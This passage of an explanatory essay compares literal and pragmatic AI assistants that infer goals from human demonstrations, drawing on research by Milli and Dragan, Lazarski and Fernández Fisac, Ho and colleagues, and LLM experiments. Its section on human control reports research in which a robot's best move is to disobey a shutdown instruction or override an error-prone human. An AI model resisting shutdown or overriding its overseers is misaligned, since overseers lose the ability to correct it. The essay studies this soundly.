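The better reading depends on which kind of human is more common, because both errors lower the payoff by 0.1. Reading a teacher literally lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9, and reading a literal human pedagogically lowers it from 0.85 to 0.75. A designer can't choose from the ranking alone, because comparing the two mismatches, 0.9 against 0.75, changes the human as well as the assistant, and the designer controls only the assistant.

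If a proportion p of humans teach, the pragmatic reading is better on average when p exceeds

p* = L₀ / (L₀ + L₁),

where L₀ = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) is the loss from misreading a literal human and L₁ = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) is the loss from misreading a teacher. In the grass example, p* is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. If asking pays 0.9 instead of 0.8, p* rises to 78%, and if it pays 0.7, p* falls to 14%. The ranking of the four pairings is the same in all three cases.

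An assistant can avoid committing to either reading by treating the human's type as a further unknown and applying Bayes' rule to the mixture. If it assigns probability p to her being a teacher, then after seeing her on the pavement it assigns probability 2/(3 − p) to the grass being forbidden. This exceeds 0.8 exactly when p exceeds 0.5, so the assistant switches from asking to guessing at that break-even point.

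It is hard to know what proportion of people teach, and an average across people may describe few of them. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) found that a model that let depth of reasoning vary between people predicted the data better than one that treated everyone alike, especially when people were interpreting messages. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites an experiment that sorted people into consistently pragmatic, consistently literal and inconsistent groups. These findings come mostly from studies of how people interpret language, so they are only indirect evidence about how people demonstrate tasks.

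If people do fall into types, an assistant can do better by learning a user's type. In the grass example, when half of all users teach, an assistant that always uses the same reading scores 0.875 on average, whichever reading it uses, while one that knew each user's type would score 0.925. The assistant can learn a user's type over repeated walks, since each walk on the grass doubles the odds that she is a teacher. If she takes the pavement and the assistant then asks and learns that the grass was allowed, she is certainly not a teacher. An assistant that starts with the pragmatic reading and never asks would miss this evidence unless it later saw whether its guess was right.

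Language models have had trouble acting on such evidence. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 build block structures for two speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number. Copying the previous structure always filled the gap correctly for one speaker, but did so in only 4 of 12 cases for the other. A model gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question, so it should have asked whenever it was less than 75% sure. Once it knew the speakers, it should have asked the unreliable one about all 12 gaps and the reliable one about none.

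Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the reliable speaker 11.75 questions on average and the unreliable one 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked almost none and built only 73% of the structures correctly. When the models rated their confidence instead of asking questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave lower ratings for the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions. They distinguished between the speakers but did not use the difference to decide when to ask. In a related experiment, people who typed at least one question asked questions in 37% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28% with the reliable one, even though nobody answered them.

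How clearly the human communicates can matter more than how the assistant interprets her. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated speakers who name the colour or shape of a picture, or both, and incur a small penalty for each word. A speaker who expected a literal listener used more words than one who expected a pragmatic listener. With the wordier speaker, a literal listener found the right picture 85.5% of the time and a pragmatic one 85.6%. With the terser speaker, the figures were 80.5% and 81.2%. The extra words therefore raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, compared with less than one for the pragmatic reading. For demonstrations, Milli and Dragan similarly suggest building robots that people find easier to teach.

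### A literal robot that the human cannot steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac begin their reply with their block task, in which the human can neither speak nor repeat herself. The first two blocks fit both target shapes, one wide and one tall. The human and the robot then place one more block each. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

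A literal human who wants the wide shape must place her block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. As in the grass example, a side block therefore raises the robot's probability for the wide shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 this is 1/3, so the robot adds a top block and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block, so a human who wants the wide shape gets the tall one either way.

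The ceiling is higher when the rival goal leaves more choices open. Suppose k actions are best for the true goal, and all of them are also among the m best actions for the only other goal. However carefully the human acts, the robot's probability for the true goal after seeing one of them cannot exceed

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

If someone who wanted the rival shape had four equally good opening moves instead of two, the ceiling for b = 0.2 would be 1/2. If the same actions are best for both goals, m equals k and the robot learns nothing. With more than two goals, the robot considers each goal for which the observed action is best, divides that goal's prior probability by its number of best actions, and compares the results.

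### How the same actions become signals

A pedagogic human chooses her block by imagining how a literal robot would respond. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, so the pair's reward is:

| Human's block | Robot's block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

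She imagines a robot that follows the softmax rule and so makes occasional mistakes. With b = 0.2 and an inverse temperature (β) of 1, this robot answers a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. If she wants the tall shape, starting at the side is worth 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 and starting on top is worth 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. If she wants the wide shape, starting at the side is worth 0.68 and starting on top is worth −0.24.

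Her best opening move is now different for each shape, although a literal human who wanted the tall shape would be indifferent between the two moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that an action has pedagogic leverage towards a goal if it is one of the teacher's best actions for that goal and for no other. A pragmatic robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher becomes certain that she wants the wide shape when it sees a side block, even if it had given that shape a probability of only 1%. It then adds the second side block.

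### Games that need only one round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the term "action-separable" for the games in which one round of reasoning is enough. In such a game, every goal has at least one action with leverage towards it, and using that action does not reduce the pair's reward.

The proof compares the human and robot with an imaginary team whose robot knows the goal from the start, since no real pair can earn more reward than that team. In an action-separable game, the human's first action identifies the goal without losing any reward, so the real pair earns just as much. Neither player can then gain by changing policy, and further rounds of reasoning cannot improve the result.

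The algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the two conditions and finds the signals as it goes:

1. For each goal, find the actions that a perfectly rational literal human might choose.
2. For each human action, calculate what a literal robot would believe and how an error-prone version of it would respond.
3. Use these responses to calculate the value of each human action under each goal.
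4. Assign to each goal the actions with the highest value.
5. Stop without a solution if two goals share an action, or if a signal lowers the reward that the pair can still reach. Otherwise, return the list of signals.

The robot then looks up the human's action in the list and pursues the matching goal. With 20 goals and 30 actions for each player, the algorithm evaluates 18,000 combinations. It also needs the value of each outcome to a fully informed team, which requires separate planning if the task continues for many steps.

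The conditions exclude many assistance games. One is that the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals, but the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues faces more than 10^400 possible houses, and no single block could identify one. The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fails the condition on lost reward, because the human gives up a little reward on her own work to send the useful signal. Teaching is still worthwhile in that game, but the proof doesn't cover the game.

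### The four pairings in the block task

Neither paper calculates how the four pairings perform in the block task, but the rules of the game are enough to do it. Suppose the human wants the wide shape 20% of the time, the robot knows this, and each robot chooses the best action given its belief. The success rates are:

| Human | Robot | Wide shape wanted (20%) | Tall shape wanted (80%) | Overall |
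|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The overall rates in the block task follow the 2019 ranking. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot treats every side block as a request for the wide shape, so it builds the wrong shape when a literal human wants the tall one but happens to start at the side.

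Each misreading again lowers success by 20 percentage points, so the break-even proportion of teachers is again 50%. For any b below 1/3, the break-even proportion is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than 14% of humans teach at b = 0.3, more than 78% at b = 0.1, or more than 98% at b = 0.01. The rarer the wide shape is, the less willing a designer who cares about average success should be to assume that people teach.

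The pragmatic robot can be worthwhile even if the human teaches imperfectly. At b = 0.2, it does better than the literal robot if people who want the tall shape start with the top block more than 75% of the time. But in the model they have very little reason to do so, because the advantage of starting on top is only about 0.0025 when the imagined robot's inverse temperature is 10. If the human also follows the softmax rule, her own inverse temperature must be about 430 for her to start on top 75% of the time.

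The advantage shrinks further when the robot starts with a stronger belief in the tall shape. For an imagined robot with an inverse temperature of 10 and b = 0.01, the advantage is about five billionths. A real person would need some other reason to start on top, such as a habit or an agreement.

The human would also have to imagine a robot that imagines a human who ignores it. Mu and colleagues limit their agents to this depth of reasoning, citing studies in which people typically reason no further. The block task therefore requires reasoning about as deep as people usually manage. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated how the two robots' beliefs change with the prior and both inverse temperatures, but did not test whether people send the signals.

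### Expected reward and the human's control

The reply does not depend on people being teachers, because it judges a robot mainly by how much control the human has over the outcome rather than by average success. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control because it responds more to her actions, even if its model of her is wrong. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), the undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper, calls such a robot "corrigible by design".

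Control in this sense depends only on the robot's policy. At b = 0.2, the literal robot makes the tall shape whichever of the two possible moves the human chooses, so she cannot get any other shape. With the pragmatic robot, each shape has a move that produces it. A literal human may use the wrong move, but she can learn the right one and use it next time.

This matters if the same person uses the robot repeatedly. Suppose she wants a new shape each time, still wide in 20% of cases, and starts out literal, but learns the pragmatic robot's code after one failure. She then has at most one failure with that robot, while the literal robot fails her once in every five rounds on average. The expected total number of failures is higher with the pragmatic robot through the fourth round (0.87 against 0.80) and lower from the fifth (0.92 against 1.00). People may adapt more slowly, since the senders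 in Moreno and Baggio's signalling experiment tended to keep their initial code and let the receivers adjust.

A robot can also give the human this control without assuming that she teaches. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that receive orders from an imperfect human, and separately measured how often they obey and how much reward they earn. A robot can earn more than a blindly obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys. It never earns less on average if its model is correct, but it can earn less if the model leaves out things the human cares about.

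Milli and colleagues therefore examined a robot that ignores its prior and picks the reward under which the human's orders were most probable. If the human is noisily rational, this robot follows her first order whenever any other robot that infers her preferences would. In the block task, a literal robot of this kind would assign a side block probability 1 if she wants the wide shape and 1/2 if she wants the tall one, so it would build the wide shape. After a top block it would build the tall one. It would therefore act like the pragmatic robot, with the same 60% success rate for literal humans. The human loses control in this game because the robot reads her action literally and also weighs it against a strong prior. Changing either the literal reading or the use of the prior is enough to restore her control.

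Letting the robot ask a question restores the human's control with a smaller loss of payoff. Suppose a correct shape is again worth 1, or 0.8 if the robot asks first. The literal robot would ask after every side block, because it is only 2/3 sure that the human wants the tall shape. Its average payoff would be 0.88 with a literal human and 0.96 with a teacher. The pragmatic robot would never ask, and its averages would remain 0.6 with a literal human and 1.0 with a teacher. The proportion of teachers at which the two robots do equally well therefore rises from 50% to 87.5%. A human who wants the wide shape can now get it from either robot.

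Guarantees that a robot will stay under human control depend on assumptions about the human, just as the ranking does. The Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows this for a simple assistance game in which a robot may propose an action and let the human switch it off. If the game lasts one round, the human is rational and giving feedback carries no penalty, it is optimal for the robot to let her decide. But if the game lasts 100 rounds and has two possible actions, with rewards of −1 and +1, the robot may do better to disobey her. When it proposes the bad action and she tells it to shut down, its best response is to stay on and propose the other. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves that problem, because a rational human would then say "shut down" only if she meant it.

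A human who sometimes gives the wrong instruction is harder to deal with, because a robot that allows for her mistakes may have reason to override her. The same difficulty arises with the blocks. Suppose the teacher wants the wide shape only 1% of the time, and when she wants the tall shape, she starts at the side by mistake in 5% of cases. A pragmatic robot that assumes she never makes mistakes builds the wide shape whenever she starts at the side, so about five in every six wide shapes it builds are unwanted. If the robot allows for mistakes, assuming the same error rate for both shapes, a side block raises the probability it assigns to the wide shape to only 16%. It then builds the tall shape whichever block she places, so she again has no control over the result.

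## Testing the choice on demonstrations from people

The person a pragmatic assistant works with is never exactly the teacher in its model, so the ranking of the four pairings holds only if the assistant's response is still the best one for that person. Milli and Dragan tested whether it is, using recordings of people moving through a grid that Ho, Littman and colleagues had made for *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Everyone in the recordings knew the reward, and half of them had a reason to teach it.

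### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online but lost the data from two. Each person moved a circle across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. After practising with all eight, participants crossed the grid once under each, knowing which colours were safe.

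One group earned two cents for every point they scored. The other group, the teachers, earned the same, but the researchers also told them that another person would watch their walk and then cross a different grid, and that this learner's points would count towards the teacher's bonus. The teachers never saw how a learner responded.

People in the first group took efficient routes. If orange and cyan are both safe and the shortest route crosses only orange, an observer learns nothing about cyan from it. The teachers took detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group.

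The number of revisits varied a lot among the teachers. The reported t-test implies a standard deviation of about 2.4, well above the average of 1.38, so a few people must have done much of the looping. Extra steps taken to teach lost no points in this game, and the two groups scored about the same, but a teacher in a real kitchen or office would often have to give up time or reward.

An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which has no model of teaching, recovered the rewards better from the teachers' walks than from the other walks. A literal assistant can therefore benefit from teaching without recognising it. Milli and Dragan asked how much more an assistant gains by expecting to be taught.

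### The pragmatic assistant's missing advantage

Their simulated teacher earns the points from the grid plus a bonus for informing a literal assistant. At each step the bonus is

κ · (b_after − b_before),

where b is the literal assistant's belief in the true reward function and κ sets how much the teacher cares about it. The belief starts at 1/8. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a whole walk add up to κ times the final belief minus 1/8. With κ = 4, for example, she would step on a dangerous tile and lose 2 points only if this raised the final belief by more than 1/2.

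Milli and Dragan took the model's settings from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), in which Ho, Littman and colleagues chose them to make simulated walks look like people's. One setting explains why the teachers might loop. The simulated teacher imagines an observer who expects very erratic behaviour, with a softmax temperature of 3 (the temperature is 1/β). Suppose a person can step on an orange tile or an equally useful white one. At that temperature, the observer expects her to choose orange half the time if it is safe and 34% of the time if it is dangerous. One step on orange raises the observer's belief that orange is safe only from 0.5 to 0.6, and three steps raise it to 0.76, so repetition is worthwhile. At a temperature of 0.08, the setting for people who were simply doing the task, one step would make the observer almost certain that orange is safe.

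Both assistants started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated those probabilities after every step, and guessed the most probable function at the end. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Milli and Dragan measured how often each assistant guessed correctly, first with simulated people and then with the recorded walks.

With simulated teachers, the pragmatic assistant was more accurate than the literal one, as the theory predicts. With real teachers it was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The full order on the recorded walks, from most to least accurate, was:

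1. literal assistant, people told to teach
2. pragmatic assistant, people told to teach
3. literal assistant, people doing the task
4. pragmatic assistant, people doing the task

The first pairing was significantly better than the last, which supports the theorem about which of the two mismatches is worse. The data also change the designer's decision, because the break-even proportion of teachers, L₀/(L₀ + L₁), depends on L₁, the loss from reading a teacher literally. If that loss is zero or negative, as it was here, the literal assistant is the better choice regardless of how many people teach.

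A test with so few teachers could easily miss a modest advantage for the pragmatic assistant. But the test also favored that assistant, because Ho and colleagues had chosen its settings by looking at these same walks. The settings would probably fit new people less well.

### Teachers who sometimes just do the task

Milli and Dragan suspected that people told to teach don't always do so. A literal assistant should lose less from this than a pragmatic one, because its payoffs with literal and pedagogic humans both lie between the pragmatic assistant's best and worst payoffs.

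When people were considered individually, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those doing the task, and the pedagogic model was the better fit for 70.0% of the teachers. Each group had only about 30 people, so the true proportion of teachers who fit the pedagogic model could be from about 52% to 83%. The fit for the group as a whole doesn't show these differences between people. When Ho and colleagues tested their 2018 model on each of eight reward functions separately, it explained the teachers' walks significantly better than a model without teaching for seven of them.

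Next, Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise. The pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. If the pragmatic assistant was right about almost all the pedagogic demonstrations, it must have been right about roughly two thirds of the literal ones, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.9.

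A person could also switch between teaching and simply doing the task within one walk. Milli and Dragan modelled this by mixing the two policies at every step:

P(a | s, θ) = α · P_pedagogic(a | s, θ) + (1 − α) · P_literal(a | s, θ).

For the teachers as a group, the best value of α was 0.5, but even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 predicted their steps far better than either pure model. A pure model can do very badly because of a single step to which it assigns almost no probability. If one model gives a step a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it 1/2, mixing in 1% of the second raises the probability to about 0.005. The gain is therefore stronger evidence that people occasionally depart from each model than that they teach half the time.

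The pragmatic assistant was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had α = 0.5, but only 90% of the time when each had the value estimated for one of the real teachers. The estimates clustered towards the two ends, so the average of 0.5 described few people well. The people near the literal end presumably caused most of the extra errors, which a designer who tested only the average teacher would have missed.

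Mixing explains only part of the result on real people. In simulation, the pragmatic assistant was more accurate than the literal one even at 90%, but with the recorded teachers it was no more accurate. Something else about real teaching must remove the rest of its advantage, and Milli and Dragan do not know what. They consider robustness to such unknown differences the better reason to choose a literal assistant.

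Ho and colleagues' other 2016 experiment found one difference of this kind. In it, 59 people walked to one of three goals, and some had to show a partner which goal was correct. For two goals, these teachers chose the less ambiguous route more often than the others did, as the model predicted. For the third, the model predicted no difference, but the teachers swerved more often, perhaps to make the final move towards the goal more obvious. A pragmatic assistant whose model leaves out this habit could misread the swerve.

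Teaching style may also depend on what people have to teach. The supplement in the 2026 posting of *Showing versus Doing* lists the best settings of the original teaching model for each of the eight reward functions. One setting controls how strongly the teacher favours the most informative walk. At 1, the teacher chooses walks in proportion to the observer's belief. The best value was 1 for five reward functions, but 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. Some of this spread is probably noise from fitting few people, but using one fixed setting for all eight is a strong assumption.

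### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant the mixture model, which predicts teachers' steps much better, but the assistant's accuracy did not improve. They explain that a model can get better at predicting behaviour from a known reward while getting worse at inferring the reward from behaviour.

They prove it with nine observations, which a desk can illustrate. Three owners wanted the writing layout. Two of them started by laying out a notebook and one by moving the lamp. Six owners wanted the computer layout. Two of them started by moving the lamp and four by plugging in a screen. Two models give these probabilities for the first action:

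| First action | Writing layout, both models | Computer layout, model 1 | Computer layout, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Screen | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We score each model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the nine actions, given what each owner wanted. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, which is four times as high as model 2's score of (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008.

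To score inference, we assume the assistant starts from equal odds and multiply the probabilities it gives to what each owner wanted after seeing her action. A notebook or a screen identifies the layout with certainty under both models, so only the three owners who moved the lamp affect the score. With model 1, the lamp leaves the odds equal, and the score is (1/2)³ = 0.125. With model 2, the lamp gives the computer layout a probability of 2/3. Two of the three owners wanted that layout and one did not, so the score is (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. Inference is therefore better with model 2. Milli and Dragan's paper misprints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the claim.

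Model 1 scores worse in this example only because the assistant's prior is wrong. The model matches the observed frequencies exactly, but the assistant starts with equal odds although twice as many owners wanted the computer layout. Model 2's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the assistant started with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the computer layout, model 1 would do better, scoring 0.148 to model 2's 0.128.

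This can't explain what went wrong in the grid, because every person demonstrated each of the eight reward functions once, which made equal starting probabilities correct. But even with a correct prior, if both models are imperfect, the one that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring what the person wants. Suppose an owner is equally likely to want either layout. She works slowly 90% of the time whichever she wants, and she puts the lamp on the left 60% of the time for writing and 40% for computer work. One model is right about her speed but assumes the lamp is equally likely to go on either side. Another is right about the lamp but assumes she is equally likely to work slowly or quickly. The first gives her behaviour a typical probability of 0.36, and the second only 0.26. Yet an assistant using the first model can only guess the layout, while one using the second is right 60%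 of the time.

The mixture model may have a similar weakness. It predicts better largely because it allows for odd steps, but those steps help the assistant identify the reward only if they are more likely under some rewards than others.

Steinhardt and Evans make the general point in an Alignment Forum post that machine learning is good at optimising accuracy on what we observe, but this does not ensure correct values for what we don't observe. Accuracy on both improved together in the pilot experiments of Hong and colleagues, but their error bound does not guarantee this, because the error can rise while staying below a falling bound. A designer therefore has to measure whether both improve.

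### Can an observer tell who is teaching?

When Milli and Dragan compared individual fits, they used the true reward of every walk. A deployed assistant doesn't know the reward, so it has to use the same few steps to work out both what a person wants and whether she is teaching.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, built an observer that starts out unsure of the reward and of whether the person intends to inform anyone, and updates both beliefs as it watches. On the recorded walks, its belief that the person was trying to inform was significantly higher on average for teachers, but the estimated difference was only 0.09, so a single walk would rarely identify a teacher.

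The difference between people is clearer with the true reward and all eight walks. The same paper measures how much the model's fit to each person improves when it includes teaching, which adds three settings. The average improvement was 13.5 for teachers and 3.5 for people doing the task, which is close to the 3 that three useless settings would produce by chance. The standard deviation among teachers was 8.8, so some of them again looked much like people who were just doing the task.

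*People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people tended to see a movement as communicative when it was repetitive and unlikely to serve any goal in the outside world. An assistant could likewise treat the teachers' loops as communicative, although it would miss all the teachers who never looped.

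Evidence from human observers on whether recognising a teacher helps differs somewhat from Milli and Dragan's result. For their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed each of the 464 recorded walks to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The researchers told half of these observers that the person was trying to show them the answer. Watching a teacher's walk multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and expecting to be taught multiplied them by about 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time when watching a teacher's walk, and about 77% when expecting to be taught.

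Expecting a teacher helped people slightly, though the effect was only just significant. The benefit did not differ detectably between teachers' walks and ordinary ones, so there was no sign that reading an ordinary walk as a lesson misled people as it had misled the pragmatic assistant. People may have a better model of human teachers than the assistant did, or the instruction may have made them pay more attention.

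The 2020 paper also reports that, on the recorded walks, its literal and pragmatic computer observers showed much the same pattern as the people. This suggests that the pragmatic assistant's poor result comes partly from how Milli and Dragan set it up or scored it. The 2020 paper averages the probability given to the right answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan count a guess as correct only if all three colours are right. Their stricter score magnifies errors, because an observer that is right about each colour 90% of the time, independently, gets all three right only 73% of the time.

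People can also drop a pragmatic reading when it doesn't apply. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports six experiments in which adults learned words from a speaker's choices. They drew pragmatic inferences from gestures as readily as from speech, but not when the gestures weren't part of an intentional message.

Language models have been less flexible. In Bila and colleagues' building task, one speaker gave incomplete instructions that did not reliably mean what the context suggested. Even when feedback indicated that the contextual reading was probably wrong, Claude chose it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some people in the same task also kept that reading but became less confident, while others began to vary their answers. The instructions were written, so a model might do better or worse with physical demonstrations.

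### People teaching robots

Ho and colleagues' participants thought they were teaching another person. They had also practised the task, and each key press moved the circle exactly one square. Someone who teaches a robot may not have practised and may not be able to control the movements so exactly.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked 40 non-experts in a public space to control a robot that put toppings on ice cream. The demonstrations followed several strategies, and many were inefficient, partly because people made errors in controlling the robot and partly because they were trying things out. This is a serious problem for an assistant that takes repetition as a sign of teaching, because a person who moves the arm back and forth to see how it responds would look like someone stressing an important step.

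Yu and colleagues also had people report what percentage of the task they had completed. These reports took no extra time or effort, and they showed whether the task had succeeded and which behaviour was harmless but unproductive. But they wouldn't be enough to identify a teacher, because a loop made for an observer's benefit also brings the task no closer to completion.

People's beliefs about the learner also matter. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021), a study in which ten people taught a task to a "robot" played by a researcher, argues that people find it hard to teach well without a reasonable idea of what the learner can do. The pedagogic model omits this difficulty because its teacher knows exactly how the literal assistant will update. Simulations such as those in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner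 Interactions* (2022) omit it too, because both the tutor and the learner are artificial. The pragmatic robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also still needs to be tested with people.

### A test for designers

A designer choosing between the two assistants should randomly assign people either to do the task for themselves or to teach it. The teachers should know that they are teaching an AI system and see what it can do. A third group should be told only that an assistant is watching. Real users are in this position, so only this group can show how many of them teach unprompted. Everyone should practise the controls first, and the designer should keep the practice runs to test separately whether the assistant mistakes fumbling for teaching.

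The designer should fit the human models to demonstrations from some people and test the assistants on demonstrations from others. Both assistants should interpret the same demonstrations, so that differences between people don't obscure the difference between assistants. The designer should measure how often each assistant infers the right preferences, how much probability it gives them, and how much reward it earns by acting on what it inferred in a new situation. The losses L₀ and L₁ can be calculated from these rewards, and the break-even proportion of teachers from the losses. Checking how well each human model predicts the next action helps find faults in the model, but the designer should not choose an assistant on that basis.

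The designer should report results per person, because several demonstrations from one person are not independent. For each person, the designer can subtract the literal assistant's accuracy from the pragmatic assistant's, then examine the spread of these differences. If their standard deviation is 25 percentage points, a study of 29 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 13 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 196 people. The spread also shows whether the pragmatic assistant is usually wrong for some people despite a small average advantage.
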